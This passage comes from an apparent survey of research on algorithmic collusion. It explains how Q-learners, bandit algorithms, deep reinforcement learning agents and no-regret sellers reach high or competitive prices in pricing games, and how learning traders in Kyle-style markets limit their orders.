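The estimate for defecting therefore rises slowly while the agents cooperate. Once it passes the estimate for cooperating, the agents switch to defecting, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly because they now update it in 95% of periods. Both phases push the agents back to the point where the two estimates are equal. In the limit, the cycles shrink to a single point where both estimates are about 3.51 and the agents prefer cooperating 99% of the time. For the game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925, the same calculation gives 98%. Waltman and Kaymak's condition predicts competition in that game, but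 their agents remember only the last payoff from each action.

Cooperation of this kind requires an exploration rate below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The threshold exploration rate is 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. Banchio and Mantegazza note that researchers usually set the exploration rate at 10% or less. The agents always learn to defect above the threshold, while the outcome below it depends on their initial estimates. The proof assumes that both agents start with the same estimates. Without that assumption, the paths of their estimates become chaotic, though Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the agents still cooperate about as often on average.

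The effect disappears if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed. The payoffs from defecting and cooperating always differ by 0.2, so the gap between the estimates then follows

d(Q_D − Q_C)/dt = α × [0.2 − (Q_D − Q_C)].

It approaches 0.2 whatever the partner does, and the agent learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for any game in which one action is always strictly best, whatever algorithms the other players use. They extend the result to games in which players can find the equilibrium by repeatedly ruling out inferior actions, as long as all players learn this way and explore little.

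### Updating the prices a seller did not charge

An agent could equalise its learning speeds by always choosing at random, but then it would never act on what it learned. It could instead use counterfactual updating, working out what its other actions would have earned and updating those estimates too. In the example above, two periods of joint cooperation would raise the estimates to 3.54 for cooperating and 3.57 for defecting. Both agents would then defect, and they would not return to cooperation because each period of joint defection would show them that cooperating alone would have earned even less.

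*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tested the difference in a simulated market, whose design Banchio and Mantegazza describe. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply, and the seller with the lower price serves all buyers, who pay up to 10. The sellers choose from 100 evenly spaced prices between 0.01 and 10 and always charge the one with the highest estimate. The one-period game has two equilibria, with both prices at about 2.03 or both at about 2.13.

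Sellers that updated their estimate only for the price they had charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while those that also updated their estimates for the other prices, taking the rival's price as given, could end up competing. Each seller would earn 4 per period at a joint price of 10, compared with about 0.06 at 2.13.

Banchio and Mantegazza show why in a version with only two prices, 0.5 and 2. Two sellers who both charge 2 earn 1 each, and two who both charge 0.5 earn 0.625 each. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing. During a price war, a seller that updates only its estimate for the price it charges keeps its old estimate of 1 for the high price, so it returns to that price once its estimate for the low price has fallen far enough. A seller that updates both estimates also lowers the one for the high price, because charging 2 would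 have earned nothing during the war.

Counterfactual updating requires the seller to know how much it would have sold at other prices. Asker and colleagues found that a partial substitute, building simple economic reasoning into the first kind of seller, also changed its prices significantly.

### When sellers try the same prices together

Sellers can also misjudge the gain from undercutting a rival because they experiment at the same time. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that use the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which deterministically picks the action with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), two identical deterministic algorithms explore symmetrically, so neither ever observes what it would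 gain by undercutting the other.

In the game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925, sellers who always try the same price at the same time earn a profit of 0.223 at the low price and 0.337 at the high one. The high price therefore looks better to them, and they have no data showing otherwise. It looks better whenever the rival's price matches the seller's own in more than about 69% of trials.

In spontaneous coupling, agents experiment independently and only their estimates move together. Other recent models need a more direct link between sellers. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which sellers reach high prices if they correlate their experiments or imitate each other's prices, but converge to the Nash equilibrium if they experiment independently. In the paper's own model, sellers repeatedly fit an incorrect demand model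 and charge the price that looks best under that model, and they reach high prices without exact synchronisation.

Timing matters for Q-learners as well. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses agents like those of Banchio and Mantegazza and varies how often sellers update at the same time. Sellers that rarely updated together hardly colluded. This fits the coupling mechanism, which depends on both agents switching almost together, and makes it less plausible in markets where firms change prices at different times.

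More exploration also reduced collusion at first, but the collusion index rose again at very high exploration rates. This was because the agents chose prices at random more often, and random prices were higher on average, not because the agents had learned to collude.

### Too little exploration

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive outcomes among independent Q-learners to imperfect exploration rather than to the algorithm's sophistication. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add that the agents in Abada and Lambin's study do not retain enough information to make threats. These agents reached high prices only when their ability to explore was limited.

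In the 2023 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, agents without memory charged high prices only under optimistic initialisation, which seems to fit this explanation better than coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis suggests how the results can be reconciled. Agents that start with a high exploration rate first learn to defect, because defecting is then the only stable outcome. It remains stable as exploration fades, so the agents keep defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations held exploration at 10% and started with optimistic estimates, which makes it easier to begin in the cooperative region.

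### Prices that lock in

Coupled agents keep moving between cooperation and defection, but if exploration stops, a high price can become permanent. Chica and colleagues prove this for any number of Q-learning firms and any finite set of prices. Each firm remembers last period's prices and uses Boltzmann exploration until a fixed date. After that, it always charges the price with the highest estimated value but keeps updating its estimates.

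Let H be a high price that earns a firm π per period if every firm charges it. The firms will charge H forever if two conditions hold for each of them on the day experimentation ends:

- H has the highest estimate, both in the current state and in the state where everyone charged H last period.
- In the second of these states, the estimate for every other price is at most π/(1 − δ), which is the value of charging H forever.

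The first condition makes every firm charge H, and the market then stays in the state where all firms have just charged H. The firms now update only their estimate for H in that state, which moves towards π/(1 − δ). The second condition ensures that this estimate never drops below the estimate for any other price. The firms no longer update their other estimates, even if those are wrong.

In the earlier example of a rival that never reacts to a price cut, charging 1.925 forever was worth 6.75, while undercutting forever was worth 7.36. A firm whose estimate for undercutting is stuck at 5 would never learn that undercutting is worth more.

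The conditions concern what the firms have learned, so Chica and colleagues also ask whether learning can bring them about. They start with all estimates at zero and follow a single path, on which every firm happens to charge H throughout the experimentation phase. No firm ever tries to undercut, so none learns that undercutting pays. The probability of lock-in is at least the product, over all firms and all periods of experimentation, of

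1 / (1 + m × e^(−y/β)).

Here m is the number of prices other than H, β is the Boltzmann temperature, and y is a lower bound on the firm's estimate for H in that period. In the first two periods y is zero, so with n firms the product is at most (m + 1)^(−2n). For two firms and 15 prices, that is 1 in 50,625, and it shrinks further with every period of experimentation.

This lower bound counts only one of many paths, so it does not estimate how often lock-in happens, but it does prove that lock-in is possible without punishment or communication. The same argument applies to any price with positive profits, including the competitive price, so the price the firms end up charging depends partly on chance during experimentation. Chica and colleagues also prove that a random initial table can produce lock-in, but the proof requires the learning rates during experimentation to sum to less than 1/4.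 With a constant rate of 0.15, the sum exceeds this limit after two periods.

The theorem does not settle why prices were high in the 2020 experiment, where the agents had tried undercutting many times. Chica and colleagues point out that after such long exploration, the second condition can hold because the firms have learned that rivals punish price cuts. The same conditions therefore cover both enforced collusion and high prices that result from ignorance. In one extreme case, which they call naive collusion, every firm charges H regardless of what happened before. This is an equilibrium only if charging H is also an equilibrium of the one-period game, and a test that looks for punishment would not detect it.

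### Would competent firms correct the error?

A firm may not profit from correcting such mistakes. Calvano and colleagues assumed it would when they objected in 2020 that firms would soon discard a program that makes them. Suppose Alice's owner gives her counterfactual updating. She learns to defect, Bob's estimate of the payoff from cooperating falls sharply, and he defects too. Alice earns an extra 0.2 per period until Bob defects, then about 2 instead of about 3.5. An owner who compares profits before and after the upgrade would want the old program back.

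Even a seller that experiments optimally may stop searching and settle on a price that is not the most profitable one, because it learns about a price only by charging it. Chica and colleagues cite this result from a 1974 paper by Rothschild.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) has each firm strategically choose a pretrained pricing policy and a learning rate for the next 10,000 periods. Some combinations that keep prices high are equilibria, so neither firm would gain by switching to another available option. With a finer choice of learning rates, one of the two policy types that had supported such an equilibrium no longer did, while the other still sustained collusion at around 40%. This is evidence that strategic firms may continue using programs that keep prices high, but it applies only to the alternatives offered.

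The objection is stronger when a modest improvement removes the error without requiring the firm to knowingly give up profits. A developer might add simple economic reasoning because it is good engineering, and the results of Asker and colleagues suggest that this would change prices. Firms could also disrupt the coupling unintentionally by repricing at different times.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that high prices can arise without threats even when sellers optimise. In their model, the first seller installs a no-regret algorithm, whose average profit is eventually at least as high as that of the best fixed price in hindsight. The second seller then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. Even if the second seller only draws prices from a fixed distribution, and so cannot threaten the first, both earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit. If the first seller's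 algorithm belongs to a particular class of no-regret algorithms, the second can choose a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

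## Which learning algorithms reach high prices and which compete

Most of the evidence so far comes from Q-learning, but firms can choose among many learning algorithms, which do not all lead to the same prices. Researchers have proved results about the long-run behavior of some of these algorithms. The evidence on neural networks comes mostly from experiments, whose results sometimes conflict.

### What Q-learners with memory can learn

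Under the folk theorem of game theory, patient players in a repeated game can sustain roughly any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff. This is the most a player can earn when the others act to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925, a rival hurts a seller most by charging 1.473, and the seller's best reply then earns 0.223. Patient sellers can therefore sustain any feasible profits above 0.223 each, including the 0.337 each earns when both charge 1.925.

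In the March 2026 version of *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (originally 2024), Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues proved that independent Q-learners can reach nearly all of these outcomes. The agents must be patient, see each other's actions and remember enough past periods. Each agent updates an entry in its table by smaller steps the more often it has used that entry. The equilibrium must be strict, meaning that every deviation loses money, and the agents' estimates must start close to that equilibrium's values.

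The last condition matters most. Suppose two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 both follow win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price game. After two equal prices, charging 1.925 is worth 6.75 and charging 1.473 is worth 6.67. After two different prices, charging 1.925 is worth 6.42 and charging 1.473 is worth 6.64. An agent whose estimates are all within 0.039 of these values makes the same choices as it would with the exact values. By the theorem, agents that start with estimates close enough to these values, and learn in small enough steps, will very probably keep making these choices forever.

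But always charging 1.473 is also a strict equilibrium, because charging 1.925 against a rival that always charges 1.473 is worth about 0.1 less. The same reasoning shows that Q-learners can also settle on the competitive price. Agents that start as in the 2020 experiment, with values based on a rival that prices at random, would have initial values of about 5.91 for the low price and 4.55 for the high one, so the theorem does not initially apply to them. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues call algorithmic collusion an inherent feature of learning by several agents, but they prove only that it can last once the agents are near it. They leave open how large the set of suitable starting points is, which would indicate how likely each outcome is.

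Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, proved a similar result for smooth fictitious play. Players who learn this way form beliefs about the others from past play and usually choose the best reply. The result requires players to see each other's actions, remember enough, be patient enough and respond accurately enough. The proof covers games that have a potential. These include every symmetric game with two players and two actions, such as the stag hunt and the two-price game.

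### Which outcome lasts

The way learners explore may decide which of the many possible outcomes they reach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, studied players who each hold a belief about how their rivals behave and play a nearly optimal reply to it for a long stretch. Each player then tests the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted profit the player expects and f is an increasing function. Players who expect high profits therefore rarely experiment.

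With ξ = 0.1 and f(V) = V, a seller in the two-price game that expects 6.75 from the high price abandons a correct belief about once in 5.6 million tests. One that expects 4.46 from the low price does so about once in 29,000 tests, so competition is much easier to disrupt. The player with the lowest value is the most likely to disrupt any arrangement, and in the long run these learners spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that make the lowest value as high as possible.

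Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough, receive accurate signals and use suitable learning settings, each firm earns more than its competitive profit in every outcome that survives in the long run. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit.

In the stag hunt, these learners would favour hunting stag together, whereas log-linear learners mostly hunt hare. The equilibrium that survives therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game. The result does not apply to Q-learners, because they usually explore on a fixed schedule, however profitable their current prices are. It also concerns the very long run, as the 5.6 million tests in the example suggest.

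Q-learners can cooperate even if they keep exploring, as sellers in a changing market would probably have to. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) let Q-learners that remember one period explore at a constant rate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such agents never settle completely, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure how they divide their time between strategies. The agents can spend most of their time on cooperative strategies. A boundary calculated from the average direction of learning predicted well when agents would do something other than mostly defect.

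Agents without memory seem to cooperate under a narrower range of settings. The formula for spontaneous coupling assumes very small learning steps. At an exploration rate of 0.00001, it allows cooperation for almost any growth factor g above 1. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports simulations at that exploration rate. When the learning rate was lowered from 0.05 to 0.005, cooperation appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more, even though the smaller steps should have brought the results closer to the formula.

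### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks in place of a table. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning with two such methods, the deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price and limits how much these probabilities change at once.

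Two sellers competed in three markets. In the first, they sold identical products, and the cheaper seller served the whole demand, which was 1 − p at a price of p. The second market added a limit on how much each seller could supply. The third used the same type of demand as the 2020 experiment.

Tabular Q-learning tended to produce higher and more widely spread prices, while DQN and PPO generally ended up closer to the competitive price. Tabular agents with higher learning rates consistently earned more than slower learners, and their prices varied a lot with the information they received. Deep agents quickly outperformed pretrained tabular ones. High prices were even less likely when DQN and PPO competed with each other.

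Frick obtained the opposite result for PPO. In the market from the 2020 experiment, PPO agents reached a profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever their rival did, without punishing price cuts. An agent that always charges a high price is easy to undercut, which may be why prices fell when PPO agents competed against a different algorithm. Deng and colleagues also tested this type of market, so the difference between their results and Frick's probably comes from how each study set up the algorithm. Friedrich and colleagues' deep learning agents also charged high prices, in their case for airline seats. Prices are therefore hard to predict from the name of a deep learning method alone.

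Frick's main experiment used soft actor-critic, a method that learns values and a pricing strategy together and keeps the strategy partly random so it continues to explore. After 50,000 periods, the profit index averaged about 0.30 over 100 runs and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. The average is well below the 0.85 of the 2020 experiment, but the agents needed only about a twentieth of the time. At one period per hour, 50,000 periods still take almost six years.

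An index of 0.30 is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because Frick's benchmark for sellers who pick prices at random is 0.40. Frick therefore forced price cuts and found that 36% of them were unprofitable. In these cases, the rival responded with a lower price for one period, and both prices then climbed back gradually. However, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so the price paths are better evidence that the agents learned to punish than the percentage, which does not show it alone.

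Profitable price cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so even agents that did not deter them were close to a best reply. When Frick repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83% remained unprofitable. This test is stricter than a single cut but less strict than the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran on Q-learners, which searched for the most profitable deviation. With three sellers, the average index fell to about 0.25. With four, a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

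Frick cites proofs by Possnig that certain actor-critic algorithms converge to collusion, but notes that the proofs do not cover the large neural networks and randomised strategies in this experiment.

### Why many simple learners compete

Multi-armed bandit algorithms are simpler than Q-learning. They track how much each price has earned and usually ignore the rival's past prices. Bichler and colleagues consider them more realistic for online retail because they need only the seller's own profits and adapt faster. Many of them are no-regret algorithms.

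Bichler and colleagues proved that an important group of learning algorithms, called mean-based, converges to the competitive price or one next to it. A mean-based algorithm almost never chooses a price that would have earned clearly less on average than another price against all of the rival's past choices. The proof covers markets where the cheapest seller serves everyone and two others where demand responds more gradually.

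A small example shows why prices fall. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply. Each sets a price of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the cheaper seller sells 1 − p units, where p is its price.

- A price above 0.5 is never a best reply. Whatever the rival tends to do, some lower price earns more.
- Once both sellers have stopped charging more than 0.5, a seller at 0.5 sells only when its rival charges 0.5 too. It then earns 0.125, while a price of 0.4 would earn 0.24.
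- The same reasoning rules out 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in turn. Even at 0.2, matching the rival earns 0.08 and undercutting it earns 0.09.

Only the price 0.1 is left. Mean-based sellers go through these steps as they learn. After they abandon a price, the periods in which they charged it make up a shrinking share of their history, until the next price down has the higher average payoff.

This works because the sellers compare all prices against the same rival behaviour. Alice and Bob, whose errors kept them cooperating, compared actions they had tried at different times. Exp3, a common mean-based algorithm, avoids this mistake by dividing each profit by the probability of choosing that price, so profits from rarely chosen prices count for more.

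In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, most other bandit algorithms also converged to competitive prices. The exception was the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm (UCB), which kept prices high when all sellers used the same version. This effect was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices quickly became competitive when UCB competed against a different algorithm.

However, *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that a little asymmetry or randomness, for example in how UCB chooses between equally good actions, may not prevent lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents know nothing about the game or the other player's actions.

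### How a no-regret seller can end up with high prices

Mean-based sellers compete when they face each other, but the outcome can change when one seller plans around the other's algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market in which buyers together buy one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, while competition would push the price close to zero. The first seller installs a no-regret algorithm, and the second optimises against it.

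If the second seller charges 0.9 in every period, the first seller's algorithm learns to charge slightly less, and the second seller gets no customers. Cutting its own price in response would lead to ordinary competition, so the second seller does better by giving its rival a reason to charge high prices.

The second seller can do this by drawing each price at random from a fixed distribution, in which the probability that the price is at least p is 0.368/p for every p between 0.368 and 1. If the first seller charges any price p in this range, it makes the sale with probability 0.368/p and so earns 0.368 on average. The second seller can then adjust the distribution very slightly so that a price just below 1 becomes the first seller's best choice. Because the distribution never changes from round to round, a no-regret algorithm must end up charging close to the best price almost all the time.

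The first seller now charges almost 1 and makes the sale in the 36.8% of periods when the second draws a price of exactly 1. In the other periods, the second seller undercuts it with a price between 0.368 and 1 and makes the sale. The second seller's profit over all periods also averages 0.368. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, which is the level that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical results suggest. The levels they can prove are lower.

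Their general result requires much less planning from the second seller, which may use any strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing would. To earn that much, it must often charge high prices. The first seller could have undercut many of those prices with a single fixed price, and its no-regret algorithm earns at least about as much as the best fixed price would have. Both sellers therefore get a substantial share of the monopoly profit.

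The arrangement can also be an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms if the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, meaning it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another throughout.

The second seller's fixed distribution cannot act as a threat because it does not change in response to price cuts. The first seller does respond to lasting price cuts, and its response makes those cuts unprofitable. This is close to enforced collusion, although the first seller's algorithm is guided only by its own profits and nobody designed it to punish.

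The result depends on the two sellers learning differently. If both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, the price in this market becomes competitive. Other researchers have shown that the same happens if both use no-swap-regret algorithms. A mixture of algorithms therefore does not guarantee competition, although it lowered prices in experiments by Bichler and colleagues.

### Would firms choose these algorithms?

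A firm would choose its algorithm based on the profit it expects to earn against rivals that are also choosing theirs. Den Boer and colleagues call this choice a meta-game and argue that Q-learning may not be a stable choice, because a rival could exploit the algorithm while it learns. According to Frick, den Boer and colleagues' analysis allows for exceptions when firms are patient enough or the algorithms learn fast enough.

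In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, firms avoid the long learning phase by choosing pretrained strategies, which they then use against unfamiliar rivals. The study sorts the strategies by how well they do with their training partner and against a rival that exploits them as much as it can. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, does well in both cases because the rival's best reply is to cooperate. A strategy that always cooperates does well only with a cooperative partner.

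The study also classifies win-stay, lose-shift as exploitable in its version of the prisoner's dilemma, but whether the strategy is exploitable depends on the payoffs. In the game with prices of 1.473 and 1.925, a seller that always charges the lower price against a win-stay, lose-shift rival alternates between earning 0.368 and 0.223. Its average of about 0.295 is less than the 0.337 it would earn by cooperating.

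Some Q-learning strategies kept prices high even against a rival playing its best reply. UCB strategies colluded with their training partners but were often exploitable. In markets with equal costs, each type of algorithm had at least one equilibrium with high prices. Q-learners colluded less when they had less time or when their initial estimates were pessimistic, as they would be against an uncooperative rival.

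Unequal costs also reduced collusion substantially when firms chose their strategies rationally, but they lowered the profit index only modestly in the 2020 experiment. That experiment gave both sellers the same learning settings, which a firm with a cost advantage might not choose.

### Does collusion require orchestration?

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that high prices arise only if someone sets up the sellers' algorithms jointly. They call this orchestration and regard it as explicit collusion by the designers, even if the algorithms never exchange messages.

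To test the claim, Carissimo and colleagues let two designers each choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of their own Q-learner. Each setting has ten possible values, so each designer has 1,000 options and together they have a million combinations. The researchers simulated each combination 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. The sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The seller with the lower price sells a quantity equal to 6 minus that price, and sellers with equal prices split the sales. If both charge 1, each earns 2.5 and cannot gain by changing its price alone. If both charge the monopoly price of 3, each earns 4.5.

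In this meta-game, each designer chooses a seller's settings to maximize average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including those spent learning. In the only equilibrium, both designers choose the same settings and prices fluctuate only slightly above the competitive level. Some combinations of settings cannot be changed to raise one designer's profit without lowering the other's. Among these, the ones with very high prices all give the two sellers different settings, and designers who each look after their own profit would not choose them. Identical settings are therefore not a reliable sign of orchestration.

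The conclusion depends on the designers' options, which exclude letting exploration fade over time and training an agent before using it. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* is the most direct counterexample. It allows pretraining and finds equilibria with high prices, but it also finds that they weaken under realistic conditions such as unequal costs.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), which presents an earlier model, gives another reason for doubt. Players choose how their Q-learners explore, and collusion can be an equilibrium if players are allowed to choose no exploration at all. If one player switches to an algorithm that explores while the other's does not, both algorithms eventually learn the least cooperative action, so the switch destroys the cooperation it might have exploited. Carissimo and colleagues also allow an exploration rate of zero, so that option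 does not explain the disagreement. One possible explanation is that the earlier model covers only what the algorithms eventually learn, while the designers in Carissimo and colleagues' model also count profits made during learning.

Orchestration can thus lead to high prices, and Carissimo and colleagues point out that it is plausible when a platform supplies pricing software to competing sellers. The counterexamples suggest that high prices can also arise without it.

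The table summarises the results for two sellers that use the same algorithm, except in the last row.

| Algorithm | Memory of past prices | Typical outcome | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | Last period | High prices | Low patience or an unfamiliar rival |
| Tabular Q-learning | None | Competitive after long early exploration | Optimistic starting estimates |
| Soft actor-critic | Last period | Moderately high prices on average | Unclear; a third seller lowers prices only slightly |
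| DQN and PPO | Varies | Studies disagree | Market and algorithm settings |
| UCB | None | High prices | A different algorithm or more than three sellers |
| Mean-based algorithms such as Exp3 | None | Competitive | A rival that optimises against the algorithm |
| No-regret algorithm against an optimising rival | Varies | High prices | The rival also adopts a mean-based algorithm, if the first seller's is mean-based |

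## Trading, auctions and electricity markets

In the pricing game, each seller sees exactly what its rival charged, but participants in other markets see less. A trader on an exchange sees a price moved by many traders' orders, a bidder in an auction may learn only whether it won, and a power plant operator sees prices that also depend on which transmission lines are full. These differences affect whether learning agents can punish one another and what they can learn about actions they do not take.

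### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Research on learning traders builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period an asset has a value v, measured relative to its long-run average. A few informed traders know v and place orders. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to v, such as a need for cash, and their combined order is random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, y, and sets the price p = λy, where λ measures how strongly orders move the price. An informed trader who orders x units earns (v − p)x.

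Suppose there are two informed traders, and the value v and the noise orders each have a standard deviation of 1. Tran and Yu calculate that each trader orders 0.71 units per unit of v in the one-period Nash equilibrium and 0.53 in a cartel. With λ at its equilibrium level of 0.47, the average profits when v = 1 are as follows, with trader A's first.

| | B orders 0.53 | B orders 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
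| **A orders 0.53** | 0.265, 0.265 | 0.221, 0.295 |
| **A orders 0.71** | 0.295, 0.221 | 0.236, 0.236 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means "order less". Two small orders push the price up to 0.50 on average, and two large ones push it to 0.67. Traders who order less buy fewer units but pay less for each, just as sellers who charge more sell fewer units but earn more on each. The price is also less informative when traders do this, because it moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two-thirds. A perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors.

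### Price moves as a trigger

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learners. Each period brings a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. They also added investors who ignore news about the asset and trade against price movements. These investors buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, so their demand is z = −ξp. The market maker dislikes both unbalanced orders and wrong prices, and chooses p to minimise the expected value of

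(y + z)² + θ(p − v)².

The solution is

p = [ ξy + θ × E(v | y) ] / (ξ² + θ),

where E(v | y) is the market maker's best estimate of the value given the total order. If ξ is close to zero, the price equals this estimate, as in Kyle's model. If ξ is large, the added investors absorb most orders and the price is roughly y/ξ. With θ = 0.1 and ξ = 500, one unit of orders moves the price by about 0.002.

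Each of the two Q-learners sees the previous price, the previous value and the current value, and chooses among 15 order sizes, so its table has 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 and ran 1,000 sessions for each market, continuing each session until neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one order per second, that would be eight months to almost 1,600 years, so these agents, like the pricing agents, would have to train in a simulated market.

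When noise orders had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the profit index averaged about 0.75 and the agents earned about 10% more than in the competitive equilibrium. They had learned a price-trigger strategy, in which both agents placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately given the asset's value. If it had moved too far, both traded aggressively in the next period and less aggressively in the one after that.

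To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to trained markets. An order 0.25% the size of a trader's usual order did not change the agents' next orders on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading, which suggests a threshold. A larger order from one of the agents also led to aggressive trading and lowered both agents' profits in the next period. When the researchers hid the last price from the agents, the profit index dropped to zero. The agents therefore needed the price to sustain their restraint, which is better evidence for enforcement than their reaction to the orders alone.

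Dou and colleagues also explain how the agents learn this. At first, the agents order at random. Large orders are the best reply to random ones, so both agents begin to trade aggressively. This earns them little, so they lower their estimates of the value of large orders in every state. After moderate prices, these estimates eventually fall below those for small orders. Both agents then place small orders, which lead to another moderate price and so reinforce the habit.

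The result is only an approximate equilibrium. Dou and colleagues checked that no small change of strategy was profitable, but in the pricing game, agents that passed a similar test could still gain from a longer series of deviations.

### How noise makes aggressive orders look bad

With much more noise, the agents still earned more than competitors, but they no longer reacted to each other. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, in which an agent abandons aggressive orders after bad luck and rarely tries them again.

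Suppose, for example, that a trader with a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of zero chooses between two orders while its rival's behaviour stays the same. The cautious order earns 3 or 5 with equal probability, for an average of 4. The aggressive order earns −5 or 15 with equal probability, for an average of 5. Its earnings vary more because noise moves the price the trader pays on every unit. The trader starts with correct estimates of these averages, so it places the aggressive order.

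- If it loses 5, the estimate for the aggressive order falls to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3. The trader switches to the cautious order, whose estimate always stays above 3. Only a random trial can now correct the mistake. If the trader explores in 2% of periods, it tries the aggressive order once in 100 periods on average, and half of those trials bring another loss.
- If it earns 15, the estimate rises to 7. The trader places the aggressive order again in the next period, and keeps doing so until further results have pulled the estimate back down. Two losses in a row lower it to 4.6 and then 2.68, and the trader abandons the order after all.

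The trader thus corrects an overestimate within a few periods but an underestimate only after hundreds. As in spontaneous coupling, the agent updates its preferred action much more often than the alternative, but here the errors come from noise rather than the rival's changing behaviour. A lone trader loses money through this mistake, but if both traders make it, each gains from the other's restraint and both can earn more than in the competitive equilibrium.

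### When each mechanism appears

An agent can respond to a rival's larger order only if it can distinguish the order's effect on the price from noise. Suppose v = 1 and one of two traders switches from the cartel's order to the competitive one. The price formula gives the effect on the price of this switch and of a typical noise order in four markets.

| Market | Price effect of the larger order | Typical price effect of noise | What limits orders |
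|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 500, noise 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.0002 | Price trigger |
| ξ = 500, noise 100 | 0.083 | 0.2 | Over-pruning |
| ξ = 5, noise 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.02 | Over-pruning |
| Kyle's market, noise 1 | 0.083 | 0.47 | Over-pruning |

Dou and colleagues reported the results for the first three markets, and Tran and Yu reported those for the last. At ξ = 500, price triggers dominated when noise was below about 3, and over-pruning dominated when it was above about 20. The profit index fell as noise made the price a worse signal, then rose again as over-pruning became dominant.

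The market with ξ = 5 and little noise is harder to explain. Dou and colleagues argue that noise dominates the price when ξ is low, but by this calculation noise moves the price only a quarter as much as the larger order does. Price triggers may therefore stop working well before noise is large enough to hide a deviation.

Other tests support the distinction between the two mechanisms. At ξ = 500, a higher discount factor raised the profit index when noise was low, as expected under deterrence, and had little effect when noise was high. When Dou and colleagues made one agent trade more aggressively in the high-noise market, the other did not react.

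Tran and Yu found the same lack of reaction in Kyle's market. Their Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel order sizes, yet an agent that deviated for one period gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Agents with a discount factor of zero ordered even less than a cartel would, although they ignored future profits and so could not be deterred by punishment. The bias toward small orders disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. With less noise, the rival responded a little, but deviating was still profitable. These results are consistent with the price triggers that Dou and colleagues found at ξ = 500, because Kyle's market lacks the investors who make the price a reliable signal.

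### Who pays for the traders' restraint

With ξ = 500 and little noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who trade against price movements lost about 108 in total. With a noise level of 100, those investors lost about 88 and the noise traders lost about 20. Most of these losses would also occur under competition, since competing traders would earn about 49 each.

The effect on prices may matter more. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. A perfect cartel of two at ξ = 500 would order a quarter less than two competitors, which would lower this ratio by 44%. In the simulations, a higher profit index went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, whichever mechanism raised the index. As the number of traders increased, up to nine, the profit index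 generally fell and prices became more informative.

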